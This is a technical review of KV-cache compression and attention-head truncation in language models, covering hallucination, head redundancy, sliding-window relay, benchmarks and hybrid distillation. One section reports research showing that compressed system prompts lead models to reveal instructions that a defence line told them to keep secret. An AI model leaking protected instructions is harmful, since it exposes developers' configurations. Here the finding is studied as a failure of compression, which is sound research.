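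The seven tasks use short passages, mostly about invented people, places and things, so the models can't rely on what they learned in training. The shortest are 32-word biographies that give a person's birth date, university, job and city. Other passages describe several linked entities, or a chain of facts that the model has to follow. In one task, some questions use the wrong pronoun for the person, and the correct answer to those questions is "I don't know".

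Accuracy held up fairly well under moderate cuts. On the biographies, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored above 90 out of 100 until about 40% of the cache was removed. When around 90% was removed, the hallucination rate rose sharply in all five models. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues call this a phase transition, partly because the slope of the hallucination curve peaks there. But 90% was the largest cut they tried, so the slope might keep rising with larger cuts. In their appendix, they place the breakdown in accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90%, and on the task with several entities, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B and 14B declined almost in a straight line.

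The longest passages have only about 1,300 words, so the 90% figure may not carry over to very long inputs. A 175-word passage is roughly 230 tokens, and a 90% cut leaves each head about 23. The same cut to a 100,000-token text leaves 10,000. In *DropKV* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B averaged 87.80 on 11 RULER tasks when SnapKV kept 5% of the cache, compared with 91.35 with the full cache. SnapKV probably ranked the entries after the model had read the question, since it does much worse on RULER when the question is hidden.

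### Tokens that every head has lost

To explain the rise in hallucinations, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues defined the Global Eviction Ratio (GER), the share of answer tokens that no head still holds:

GER(α) = (1/|T_ans|) Σ_t 1[Σ_h S_h(t, α) = 0]

Here α is the share of the cache removed, and t runs over T_ans, the tokens in the passage that contain the answer. S_h(t, α) is 1 if head h still holds token t and 0 if it doesn't. The square bracket is 1 if every head has lost the token and 0 otherwise. If an answer has five tokens and two of them are gone from every head, the GER is 0.4.

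The hallucination rate correlated strongly with the GER. The proposed explanation is that the model has to guess when no head can read the answer. However, both rise with compression, so they would correlate even if something else caused the errors. A stronger test would compare questions at the same level of compression, or put the answer tokens back into a few heads and see whether the model recovers.

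The planted-fact experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to the second test. The GER is zero if even one head keeps the fact, but the model rarely recovered the fact unless a second head kept it too. A low GER therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use the fact.

Tokens can also disappear from every head without doing harm. Wang and colleagues kept the prompt and evicted random tokens from solutions to MATH500 problems. When every head dropped the same tokens, scores were within 0.3 points of those when each head dropped different ones, even with the cache compressed eightfold. The model restates the results it still needs, so it can still work after losing one copy.

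A fact that appears only once has no such protection. In another test, the model needed a passcode that had appeared once, 57 rounds of eviction earlier. It never recovered the passcode with random eviction, but it succeeded 84% of the time with R-KV, which favours keeping tokens unlike the rest of the cache.

### How spare copies produce a steep curve

Suppose n heads can each supply a fact, and each drops it independently with probability p. The chance that all of them lose it is

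p^n

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why moderate compression does little harm. The table shows how the chance of losing the fact changes as p rises. The last column assumes that the model needs copies of the fact in at least two of eight heads, as the planted-fact experiment suggests it might.

| Chance that a head drops the fact | All of 2 heads lose it | All of 8 heads lose it | All of 32 heads lose it | Fewer than 2 of 8 heads keep it |
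|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.001% | 4% |
| 70% | 49% | 6% | 0.001% | 26% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% | 0.08% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 43% | 3% | 81% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 19% | 94% |

With eight heads, raising the cut from 0% to 50% adds almost nothing to the chance of total loss, p^n, while going from 80% to 90% adds 26 points. But p^n is a smooth curve with no threshold, so a steep fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model has gone through a phase transition. The chance of total loss reaches 50% at p = 0.5^(1/n), which is 92% for eight heads and 98% for 32. A steep fall at 90% would fit about seven useful heads.

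Longer answers fail at lower values of p because every token has to survive in at least one head. With eight heads and a five-token answer, all five tokens survive in 98% of cases at p = 50%, 74% at 70% and 6% at 90%.

The formula also predicts a gentler decline in models with fewer heads. This fits Qwen2.5-3B, which has only two KV heads per layer and declined almost linearly on the task with several entities. But Qwen2.5-14B has eight and declined in much the same way, so the number of heads can't be the whole explanation.

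### Why heads drop the same tokens

Real heads don't evict tokens independently of one another. *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* (Roy, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage, the share of tokens that survive in at least one head of any layer. Coverage fell by 3.9% when SnapKV evicted half of the entries, by 8.5% when it evicted three quarters and by 19.2% when it evicted 90%.

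Llama-3.1-8B, the main model tested, has 256 KV heads. If each head evicted tokens independently, the chance of a token disappearing from all of them at 90% eviction would be 0.9^256, or about two in a trillion. The measured loss is what we would expect from about 16 independent heads at 90% eviction and about five at 50%. Because the heads' evictions overlap, tokens disappear from all of them at much lower eviction rates than they would if the heads were independent. The losses also build up more gradually than p^n predicts for any fixed number of heads.

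The overlap arises partly because the heads rank tokens in the same way. Roy and colleagues found that SnapKV's ranking favours text near the end of the prompt in every layer. The heads also rank tokens without any information about what comes next. *Transactional Attention* (2026) describes "dormant" tokens, which receive almost no attention until a later question makes them important. Every head that ranks tokens by past attention will tend to discard them.

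Some methods remove the independence. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *PAGE*, used a version of SnapKV that averages attention over all heads and layers, then keeps the same tokens in every head and layer. When Mistral-7B had to find one record among others that looked almost the same, its accuracy fell from 99% with the full cache to zero with 6.25% of it. When Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find the right paragraph among 30, the same cut lowered its score only from 29% to 26%. The paragraphs were easier to tell apart than the records, so the size of the cut alone doesn't determine whether a model collapses.

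Making heads keep different tokens seems to help. Roy and colleagues widened the stretch of text that guides the three least focused heads in each layer, and favoured tokens that earlier layers had dropped. On Qasper with 512 entries per head, coverage rose from 86.6% to 94.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 40.01 to 42.81. This suggests that overlap in the tokens kept is harmful, although their method also changes which tokens each head considers important.

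### Heads that agree too closely

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues propose a second kind of failure, in which the answer tokens survive but the model doesn't use them. They call it representational rigidity and relate it to how many heads focus on the same token. For layer ℓ, their measure is

Consensus(ℓ) = (number of different top tokens) / (number of heads)

A head's top token is the one that receives its largest attention weight. For eight heads, the consensus is 1/8 if they all have the same top token and 1 if each has a different one. Despite the name, a low value means strong agreement.

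In the Llama models, agreement between heads was highest in the early layers and fell later. In the Qwen models, it grew towards the final layers. On the biographies, Llama-3-8B's scores for different kinds of answers fell together and then collapsed, while Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell sooner for some kinds than for others and declined more gradually overall.

The collapse may happen because many heads depend on the same token. If compression removes that token, the heads must all shift their attention at once and may miss the answer. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues consider this explanation most plausible for models like Qwen, whose heads converge late.

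The evidence for this second failure is weaker than the evidence for lost tokens. Consensus counts only each head's largest weight, which often falls on an attention sink. Eight heads with the same sink as their top token would count as agreeing completely, even if the rest of their attention went to eight different facts.

Kumar and Mishra compared the 32 highest-weighted tokens of each pair of heads instead. On most of their tasks, heads agreed more in the early layers than in the late ones, even in Qwen2.5-3B and 14B. Both results could be right if late Qwen heads share an attention sink but differ in what else they attend to.

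Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the type of the answer, such as a person or a place, from the model's internal vectors. The classifiers sometimes still worked when the model hallucinated, which might mean that the information was present but unused. But a question beginning with "where" already suggests a place, so a classifier could succeed even if the vectors contained nothing about the answer itself. The planted-fact experiment offers a simpler explanation for some of these failures: the fact survived in too few heads. A direct test for rigidity would have to change how much the heads agree while leaving the same tokens in each cache.

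### Instructions that disappear early

A model can lose part of its prompt long before its average score drops. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* using system prompts, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. Each prompt contained an ordinary instruction about how to respond (the directive) and an instruction not to reveal the model's instructions (the defence). They compressed only these prompts, using five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

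When the defence came first, the models generally kept following the directive even after very deep cuts to the cache. But they began to reveal their instructions after much smaller cuts, which a test of the directive alone would not have detected. The leaks became less complete at the deepest cuts because the models had lost the text they would have revealed. With the order reversed, the models quickly became worse at following the directive.

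Suppose the two instructions have 100 tokens each, and StreamingLLM removes half of the cache by keeping the first four tokens and the latest 96. The first instruction then loses 96% of its tokens in every head, while the second loses only 4%. SnapKV has a similar bias because it chooses what to keep partly by using the last few tokens, which belong to the second instruction.

Chen and colleagues then made eviction "fair" by keeping the same share of each instruction:

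b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

where n is the number of tokens in an instruction and b is the number kept. They scored the change by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the reduction in leakage, both measured from 0 to 1. Over cuts of 40% to 70%, Llama3 gained 0.22 with StreamingLLM but only 0.05 with SnapKV and 0.01 with H2O.

Keeping equal shares of both instructions isn't enough, because it also matters which words stay. The K-Norm method kept similar shares of both, but the model still followed directives badly and leaked. Some instructions also fail sooner than others. In prompts with several instructions, Llama3 almost always obeyed those about which language to use when StreamingLLM removed little, but soon failed to as it removed more.

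### Where different methods collapse

The next table gives the share of the cache left when scores fell, or the smallest share tested if they held up. It adds token-eviction results from *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026), which tested a reasoning model, and *RetentiveKV* (2026), which tested the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. For methods that truncate heads, the shares come from the cache formula given earlier. Those for DuoAttention and PruLong rest on estimates from their critical footprints.

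| Method and task | What it cuts | Cache left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PruLong, travel planning | Heads | 87% | Below 90% of full score |
| DuoAttention, travel planning | Heads | 83% | Below 90% of full score |
| Attention-based eviction, reasoning (*Not All Thoughts Need HBM*) | Tokens | 70% to 50% | Accuracy falls from 22% to 0% |
| DuoAttention, recall | Heads | 36% | Below 90% of full score |
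| RazorAttention, needle test | Heads | 25% on long texts | 80% of full score |
| PruLong, recall | Heads | 21% | Below 90% of full score |
| RLKV, Math500 | Heads | 41% to 21% | Falls from 93% to 50% of full score |
| FINCH and Ada-KV, short passages (Ananthanarayanan and colleagues) | Tokens | About 10% | Hallucination rises sharply |
| Older eviction methods, images and text (*RetentiveKV*) | Tokens | 5% to 10% | Abrupt fall |
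| SnapKV with one ranking for all heads, similar records (Kumar and Mishra) | Tokens | 6% | Accuracy falls to 0% |
| SnapKV, RULER (*DropKV*) | Tokens | 5% | No collapse, 96% of full score |
| HeadKV-R2, question answering | Tokens | 3% | No collapse, 90% of full score |

A 90% cut by token eviction and an 80% cut by head truncation remove different things, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. In a model with 256 KV heads and a text of 100,000 tokens, 90% eviction with equal budgets leaves every head with 10,000 entries, which can come from anywhere in the text. The average token survives in about 26 heads, but an individual token may survive in any number from none to all 256. If the model has already read the question, the surviving entries may include everything it needs to answer.

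After truncation at a sparsity of 0.8, 51 heads keep the whole text and the other 205 keep almost none of it. The GER is zero because those 51 heads keep every distant token, and it stays zero as long as even one head has full context. Tokens missing from every head therefore can't be why RLKV and DuoAttention fail at high sparsity. The full-context heads may be the wrong ones or too few, or the truncated heads may need longer windows of recent text.

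An experiment could separate these causes by keeping each distant token in 51 heads chosen at random for that token, instead of using the same 51 for every token. The cache would hold the same number of entries and every token would remain in some heads, but no head would have the whole text.

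## Does a small loss prove that the cut heads were not needed?

DuoAttention truncated the cache for half of Llama-3-8B's KV heads, and the model's LongBench average did not fall. Those heads may still need information from distant text. A head may have attended to that text before its cache was truncated, or it may get the same information through another head. The test may also be too easy to reveal the damage.

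### Reading the text before losing it

HeadKV shrinks the cache only after prefill, so it can't remove what the heads have already gathered from distant passages. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, eviction after prefill has no effect, because the model has already computed that token with the full cache. Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted H2O and TOVA for comparison with DuoAttention, so they treated the last 50 tokens of each prompt as generated tokens. The model then had to process the end of the prompt with a reduced cache.

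DuoAttention cuts earlier than HeadKV. It processes the prompt in chunks and shrinks a truncated head's cache back to its fixed size after each one. Within a chunk, the head can attend to everything earlier in that chunk, plus the sinks and recent tokens kept from previous chunks. If chunks are four tokens long and a head keeps one sink and two recent tokens, then at token 9, the first of the third chunk, the head can attend to tokens 1, 7, 8 and 9. At token 12, it can attend to token 1 and tokens 7 to 12. For a text of L tokens and chunks of K tokens, the head's computation grows in proportion to L × K instead of L².

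In the long-context tests, the chunk size K was 32,000 tokens, so a typical LongBench text fits into one chunk, and the truncated heads could attend to all of it until the last 50 tokens of the prompt. DuoAttention's LongBench scores therefore provide little evidence on whether those heads need distant text while the model reads a document. The needle tests are stricter because a text of 1,048,000 tokens takes 33 chunks, and the truncated heads had lost access to most needles long before the question. Training was also stricter, because it limited these heads to the first tokens and nearby text throughout the prompt.

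When Bhaskar and colleagues reduced the chunk size from about 32,000 to 8,000 tokens, DuoAttention and PruLong lost up to 20% of their performance. For a text of 100,000 tokens in the Princeton setting, we estimate that a truncated head covers about 34% of the pairs of a token and an earlier token that full attention covers with the larger chunks, and about 10% with the smaller ones. At least some of these heads had evidently been attending to useful distant text during prefill.

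Lost information may not be the only cause, though. In another experiment, on ProLong-8B, the Princeton team trained the model's weights while PruLong learned which heads to truncate. Training used a sliding window that moved in blocks of 128 tokens. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, the resulting model recalled facts best with chunks of 128 tokens and did worse with larger ones. Larger chunks only give the truncated heads more to read, so lost information can't explain this result. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model had adapted to one window size and that other chunk sizes hurt its performance. A model with fixed weights may likewise do worse with small chunks partly because it wasn't trained with them.

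PruLong's best result also limits the objection. With chunks of 8,192 tokens and 30% of heads at full context, Llama-3.1-8B kept 96% of its recall score on prompts that averaged about 12 chunks. For this task, the other 70% of heads could do without most distant text during both prefill and the answer. The results don't support the same conclusion for re-ranking, where the model kept only 54% of its score.

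### Passing information from window to window

A truncated head can also receive distant information indirectly. Each token's vector includes what earlier layers gathered from its window, so the next layer can carry that information one window further. If every head sees W tokens including the current one, each layer extends the reach by W − 1 tokens, and the furthest possible reach is

number of layers × (W − 1)

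With 32 layers and a window of 256 tokens, information can travel up to 8,160 tokens. *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially the same formula, but it describes only which paths exist, not how much information survives along them.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tested this with secret codes. Each prompt gave a code, continued with filler about trees, roads and the weather, and ended by asking for the code. Every head kept only the latest 512 tokens. The researchers compared the model's scores for four candidate answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They tested a short and a longer introduction to the code, and varied how far outside those 512 tokens the code was when the model answered.

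| Model | Just out of reach, short introduction | Just out of reach, long introduction | Eight tokens further, long introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32% | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

When the code was just out of reach, the last token of the prompt could not attend to it, but the rest of the question still could. The model may have looked up the code at one of those tokens and then read it from there. When the code was eight tokens farther away, almost all of the roughly ten-token question was also out of reach. The filler tokens, which come before the question, must then have carried the code forward. Mistral and Muse Glimmer, which both have sliding windows in their original designs, could do this reliably. Muse Glimmer is also the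 largest model in the test, so the advantage may not come only from the windows. The cache in this test also dropped the attention sinks, which truncated heads normally keep, and this may have hurt the weaker models.

Even in the last column, the code is only about 520 tokens back, barely more than one window. Longer distances are much harder. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) reports three needle tests on Llama-3.1-8B with every head restricted to four sinks and 252 recent tokens. With 32 layers, the model could in theory reach well beyond 4,000 tokens, the length of the text, but its scores fell from nearly 100% with full attention to 14.6%, 13.8% and 19.6%.

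These scores also give a rough estimate of how far back the model can usefully reach. If the needles are spread evenly through the text and the model finds all those within a certain distance, a score of 14% to 20% means a distance of about 550 to 800 tokens, which is two or three windows rather than 32.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a short reach. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the useful distance is proportional to the window size, however many layers the model has. Each layer adds the output of attention to the token's existing vector, which keeps most of the weight. If α is the weight on the existing vector, only a share 1 − α comes through attention. A signal that shrinks by this factor with every window it crosses falls to 1% of its strength at a distance of

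W × ln 100 / |ln(1 − α)|

The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) gives the resulting reach as 1.5 windows for α = 0.95 and 2 windows for α = 0.9. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) also describes the practical reach as growing much more slowly than the number of layers would suggest. The formula treats attention as a fixed mixture, but a real head can concentrate on the one token that carries a fact. This could explain why some needles are retrieved from slightly further away.

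Gu and colleagues found that relay is also a poor substitute for memory in longer work. They gave Qwen3-8B an average of 2,048 cache entries per head on AIME25, a mathematics test. The model solved 65.4% of the problems with the full cache and 59.2% when a trained network chose which entries to keep. It solved only 12.1% when each head kept the most recent entries under the same budgets. Its solutions ran to about 18,000 tokens with the full cache, so a cache of recent entries would eventually lose the problem statement. In 17 transcripts of software work, a similar recency rule had dropped the original entries for 37 of 39 facts by the time the model needed them.

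These experiments restrict every head in the same way. DuoAttention and RazorAttention leave some heads with full context, and one such head can move a distant fact into the windows of truncated heads in later layers in a single step. Relay from full-context heads therefore probably matters much more than relay through a chain of windows.

Relay explains how a head can do without its distant cache entries, so it is an objection only to the stronger claim that the head plays no part in using distant information. An experimenter could test the stronger claim by first deleting the truncated heads one at a time. If the model still works when a head is truncated but not when it is deleted, that head does something necessary with nearby text, which may include facts that another head has retrieved. The experimenter could check for this by changing the distant fact and seeing whether the truncated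 head's output changes too.

### What the evicted entries would have added

A head can lose text it would have used and still produce nearly the right output. According to the truncation formula, the change in output depends on the share of attention the lost entries would have received and on how far their average value is from that of the kept entries. Gu and colleagues measured this share at about 0.2, so the heads in their test had not been ignoring the evicted text. A small loss in accuracy may only mean that the remaining text supported the same output.

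Gu and colleagues recover some of what eviction removes by sorting the evicted entries into clusters and replacing each cluster with a centroid, whose key and value are the cluster's averages. A centroid for n entries counts n times in the softmax, alongside the entries that the head has kept. RazorAttention's compensation token is weighted the same way but is a single average. The centroids' combined output closely matched what the evicted entries would have contributed, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.96 in most layers (1 would mean the same direction). The team also tried separate memories that the model reads outside the softmax, but these reached only −0.09 to 0.44, and making them larger hardly helped.

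The gain in accuracy was smaller than this match might suggest. With 64 cache places reserved for centroids and the same total budget, Qwen3-0.6B's score on Math500 rose from 48 to 52, while Qwen3-8B's score on RULER rose only from 76.65 to 77.15. Math500 has 500 problems, so part of the four-point gain could be chance. But a larger gain on Math500 makes sense, because an average can preserve the gist of a long solution, while most RULER tasks need one exact entry.

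In the earlier example, a head drops 10,000 tokens, one of which had a score of 12 for the question while the others had 0. With 64 equal clusters, the important token shares a centroid with about 155 others. The centroid's average score is 0.08, so it contributes about 170 to the softmax sum, while the token alone would have contributed 163,000. Clustering preserves the fact only if it gives the important token a centroid nearly to itself.

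These numbers don't transfer directly to DuoAttention's truncated heads, because Gu and colleagues evict selected entries from all heads, including those that depend heavily on distant text. For a truncated head, an engineer could restore the full cache and measure the share of the head's attention that goes to distant text. A low share would be much better evidence that the head makes little use of distant text than an unchanged benchmark score.

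### Heads that cover for each other

Cutting heads one at a time can make a whole group look useless, as with the OR gate described earlier. Suppose two heads each look up the same fact and add 6 points to the right answer's score, while the best wrong answer has 4 points. With both heads intact, the right answer scores 12 to the wrong answer's 4. If only one head loses access to the distant text, the right answer still leads 6 to 4. If both lose access, the right answer has 0 points and the model answers incorrectly.

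If D is the loss in accuracy caused by a cut, the interaction between heads A and B is

D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

In this example, D is 0 for each single cut and 100 points for the joint cut, so the interaction is +100. If the model needed both heads, D would be 100 points for each single cut and for the joint cut, so the interaction would be −100. An interaction of zero means that the joint loss equals the sum of the two single losses.

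When two heads can each retrieve the same fact, the selection method determines which mistake is likely. A method that truncates one head at a time and measures the damage will rate both as dispensable and may cut both. A method that ranks heads by attention will score both highly, because both attend to the fact, and may keep one more than the model needs. DuoAttention trains all its gates together, so once one head's gate has fallen, closing the other would damage the model's output. This protects the model's accuracy, but the truncated head may be just as capable as the one that was kept.

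Of the experiments described so far, the planted-fact experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing joint cuts. Going from eight heads that kept the fact to three lowered the score by about 3 points per head, while going from three to one lowered it by 40 points per head. An experimenter who removed the fact from one head at a time would probably see only small losses.

PruLong's best choice of heads seems to depend on the sparsity. This is a less direct sign that heads interact, and imperfect training could also explain it.

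However, the remaining heads can't make up for the loss of some groups. In SGD-KV's reverse cut, accuracy collapsed even though three quarters of the heads still had full context. Any spare capacity for that task was mostly within the top quarter of heads.

A proper test would not take much compute. An experimenter could truncate each of Llama-3-8B's 256 KV heads alone, then truncate a few hundred of the 32,640 possible pairs, chosen at random, and some larger groups. They could then compare the loss from each pair or group with the sum of the losses from truncating its heads one at a time. The test should also include pairs of heads that attend to the same tokens, since these are the most likely to replace each other.

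### Tests that don't need distant text

Some benchmark questions have answers near the end of the text, and a model can answer others from what it learned in training. The scores that Xiao and colleagues report for StreamingLLM help identify tests with such questions, because StreamingLLM limits every head to the same part of the text. Here it kept half of the cache, roughly the latest half of the text. The next table is for the million-token version of Llama-3-8B.

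| LongBench dataset | Full cache | StreamingLLM, 50% | DuoAttention, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87.70 | 86.11 | 87.14 |
| HotpotQA | 40.37 | 39.27 | 41.63 |
| 2WikiMQA | 28.78 | 29.22 | 29.08 |
| Passage Count | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.00 |
| MultiFieldQA-en | 52.62 | 28.11 | 51.44 |
| PassageRetrieval-en | 81.00 | 49.00 | 87.00 |
| DuReader (Chinese) | 30.41 | 9.41 | 29.31 |

On the first three datasets, removing much of the text from every head hardly changes the score, so a good score there is weak evidence about the choice of heads. Passage Count is also uninformative, because the model fails it even with the full cache. StreamingLLM scored higher or lost less than two points on seven of the 21 datasets.

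DuoAttention's result survives when we leave those seven out. On the other 14, the averages are 42.5 for the full cache, 30.7 for StreamingLLM and 41.8 for DuoAttention. The share of the loss that a selection of heads K recovers is

[A(K) − A(restricted)] / [A(full) − A(restricted)]

where A is accuracy and "restricted" means that every head has the same limited view. For DuoAttention, this comes to 94%. An even better baseline would truncate every head to the same 320 entries as DuoAttention's truncated heads.

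Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, found a similar problem with token eviction. They changed SnapKV's ranking of entries to also account for how removing each entry affects the output, and tested the change in 96 combinations of task, model and budget. It raised the score in 72.6% of the cases where SnapKV had scored below the full cache, but in only 32.4% of the others. Part of that gap may be chance, because an unluckily low SnapKV score makes both the full cache and the new ranking look better by comparison. Even so, when compression does not lower the score on a test, there is little room for a better method to raise it.

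A benchmark can also miss damage when the model scores near the level of guessing even with full attention. LongBench-v2 is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.5 on it with full attention and 24.4 with a 256-token window in every head. On a selection of RULER tasks, the same restriction cut its score from 98.9 to 18.6. QwQ-32B's score rose from 33.2 to 35.5 on LongBench-v2 but fell from 98.2 to 16.5 on the RULER tasks. The LongBench-v2 results alone would wrongly suggest that no head in either model needs distant text.

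Asking the questions without the document would show how many answers come from training. Results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, suggest how large this share can be. The models that Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested kept an average of 93% of their full scores when every head had a window of only 64 tokens, which excluded most of the text of the five worked examples in the prompt.

Invented names and random codes rule out answers from training, and careful placement of the evidence can address most of the other problems. An experimenter could place an invented fact at least one full chunk before the question, and many windows away from it, so that the truncated heads lose it during prefill and can't easily pass it along themselves. The answer should be several tokens long, because a one-token answer would not test a cut made after prefill. The test should count only questions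 that the model gets right with the full cache and wrong with every head truncated. Repeating it with the same number of full-context heads, chosen at random, would show whether the choice of heads matters.

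## What happens when the other heads lose full attention for good?

The methods described so far cut the cache of a model that had learned to use all its heads. Accuracy may then fall only because the model was never trained to work any other way. Retraining the model with full attention permanently removed from most heads gives it a chance to adapt, and so tests how many full-attention heads the task itself requires.

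The question also matters for current models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026) surveyed 59 model releases and found growing use of hybrid designs, which keep full attention in some layers and use substitutes that need less compute or memory in others.

### Ten attention heads out of 512

In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) started from Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 query heads. They deleted one head at a time and measured how well the model could look up the value for a given key in a list of key-value pairs. They kept full attention in the heads whose removal hurt lookup most and replaced all the others with state-space heads.

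A state-space head has no cache. It keeps a state h of fixed size and updates it with each new token x_t:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

output = C_t h_t + D_t x_t

A_t determines how much of the old state the head keeps, B_t what it adds to the state, and C_t what it reads from it. D_t passes the current token straight through. In this model, each head's state holds 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, as many as an attention head of the same size stores for 32 tokens. Such a head can still carry some information from distant text in compressed form, so the experiment tests only whether a head needs to look up individual distant tokens.

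Bick and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the original on 12 billion tokens. The table shows its scores on five retrieval-heavy tests as a share of the original's, first with the key-value test and then without it. In SWDE, the model has to extract facts from web pages.

| Attention heads kept | All five tests | Without key-value test | SWDE | Key-value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 66% | 27.7 | 13.2 |
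| 5 | 88% | 87% | 66.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 95% | 93% | 71.1 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 96% | 94% | 72.5 | 99.3 |
| 512, after the same kind of training | 98% | 97% | 75.3 | 99.4 |
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 78.6 | 99.3 |

The third column is the fairer measure, because the key-value test was also used to choose the heads. By that measure, ten heads recover about 85% of the performance the model loses without any attention. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved similarly, from 52% to 96% on all five tests, with ten of its 336 heads. On six tests of general knowledge and common sense, the Llama model did as well as the original even with no attention heads.

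Ten heads are 2% of the query heads, but their cache is about 8% the size of the original, because each of the ten stores its own keys and values, while the 512 query heads in the original model share 128 KV heads.

### Whole layers and single heads

Earlier ways of building hybrids keep attention in whole layers at regular intervals, and they needed many more heads to do as well. Depending on which layers kept attention, the model reached 82% to 96% of the original's retrieval score with 96 heads in three layers, and 89% to 98% with 128 heads in four layers. A method that removes attention layers in stages reached 81% with 64 heads, 93% with 128 and almost 100% with 256.

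These comparisons also show that heads outside the top-ranked set can do the retrieval. The best of the four-layer models kept attention in layers 2, 6, 10 and 14, counting from zero. Those layers contain only four of the 20 top-ranked heads, yet the model reached 98%, more than the model that kept all 20. Other attention heads had evidently learned to retrieve during retraining. A good ranking therefore reduces the number of heads that must keep full attention, but it doesn't identify the only set that works. Bick and colleagues didn't try keeping ten or 20 random heads, so their results don't show how much of the saving comes from the ranking.

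They then deleted heads one at a time from the retrained model with 20 attention heads and 492 state-space heads. They called a head critical if removing it lowered accuracy on the key-value test below 70%. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were critical, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads. The other nine attention heads may be unnecessary, which would fit the small difference between keeping 10 and 20, or they may compensate for one another when only one is deleted.

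Removing one state-space head lowered accuracy to 1.6%, so it mattered about as much as the most important attention heads. This is probably because retrieval takes two steps. According to Bick and colleagues, some heads first gather a key and its value into a nearby token, such as the line break that follows them, and other heads later find that token from far away. The first step needs only nearby text, so a state-space head could do it.

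The state-space heads also seem to contribute to retrieval. With 20 attention heads in place, shrinking each state to an eighth of its size lowered the retrieval score from 96% to 90% of the original model's. Shrinking each state to a sixteenth lowered it to 81%.

These findings concern fairly short texts, because the training sequences were 2,048 tokens long. At that length, RazorAttention would have kept the whole cache in every head.

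### Which heads carry the needle?

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, tested much longer texts with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 query heads. They paired each needle prompt with a copy that contained a different answer. They then ran the original prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on the altered copy. If m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the false one, the head's importance is

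[m(original) − m(one head swapped)] / [m(original) − m(altered copy)]

Suppose m is 10 on the original prompt, −10 on the altered copy and 9 after the swap. The head's importance is then 1/20, or 0.05. Tan and colleagues also credited earlier heads that supply information to the important ones.

Only 29 heads had an average importance of at least 0.01, while 407 were below 0.005. To check the ranking, the team disabled heads from most to least important. Needle accuracy started nearly perfect and collapsed after about 1% of the heads, or four or five, were disabled. Disabling the same number of random heads reduced accuracy far less.

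They again disabled heads by replacing their outputs with those from the altered prompt. A head that carries the needle then supplies the wrong answer, which may do more harm than supplying nothing. The collapse shows that the answer passes through these few heads, but not that the model would fail if they only lost access to the text. Tan and colleagues note that backup heads may cover for some of the 407 low-scoring heads, so not all of the 407 are proven dispensable.

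### The retrained hybrid

They next gave most heads a fixed-size state using Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent substitute for attention that can overwrite what it has stored under a similar key. They trained the first versions on about 2.3 billion tokens. The table compares ways of choosing the heads that kept full attention. The needle tests come from RULER, and the last column averages four harder tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

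| Heads with full attention | One needle, 16,000–32,000 tokens | One needle, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Needle among similar ones, 16,000–32,000 tokens | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 16.6 | 26.2 |
| 25%, random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| 25%, top-ranked within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 35.1 | 31.9 |
| 25%, top-ranked across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 | 31.7 |
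| 12.5%, top-ranked, at least one per layer | 88.7 | 81.0 | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| 10%, top-ranked, at least one per layer | 90.1 | 72.7 | 21.1 | 28.9 |

Choosing heads by importance helps. At the shorter lengths, the top-ranked 12.5% did about as well as a random 25% spread evenly over the layers, so the ranking roughly halved the number of heads needed. The ranking had an advantage, though, because it was based on shorter versions of the five needle tasks in the test.

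Random selection also did better after retraining than we might expect from Yang and colleagues' test without it, provided every layer kept some full attention. In their test, keeping full attention in a random half of the KV heads was far from enough. In HydraHead, keeping it in a random quarter of each layer's query heads was enough to find a single needle 87% of the time. The models and tests differ, but we would expect this if retraining lets the heads that keep full attention take over work that others used to do.

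More training largely closed the gap in finding a needle among similar ones. A version trained on over 15 billion tokens averaged 93.4 on this task at context lengths of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, close to the original model's 96.0. *HydraHead* keeps full attention in a quarter of the heads by default. If this version did the same, the earlier low scores came mostly from too little training, not from too few heads.

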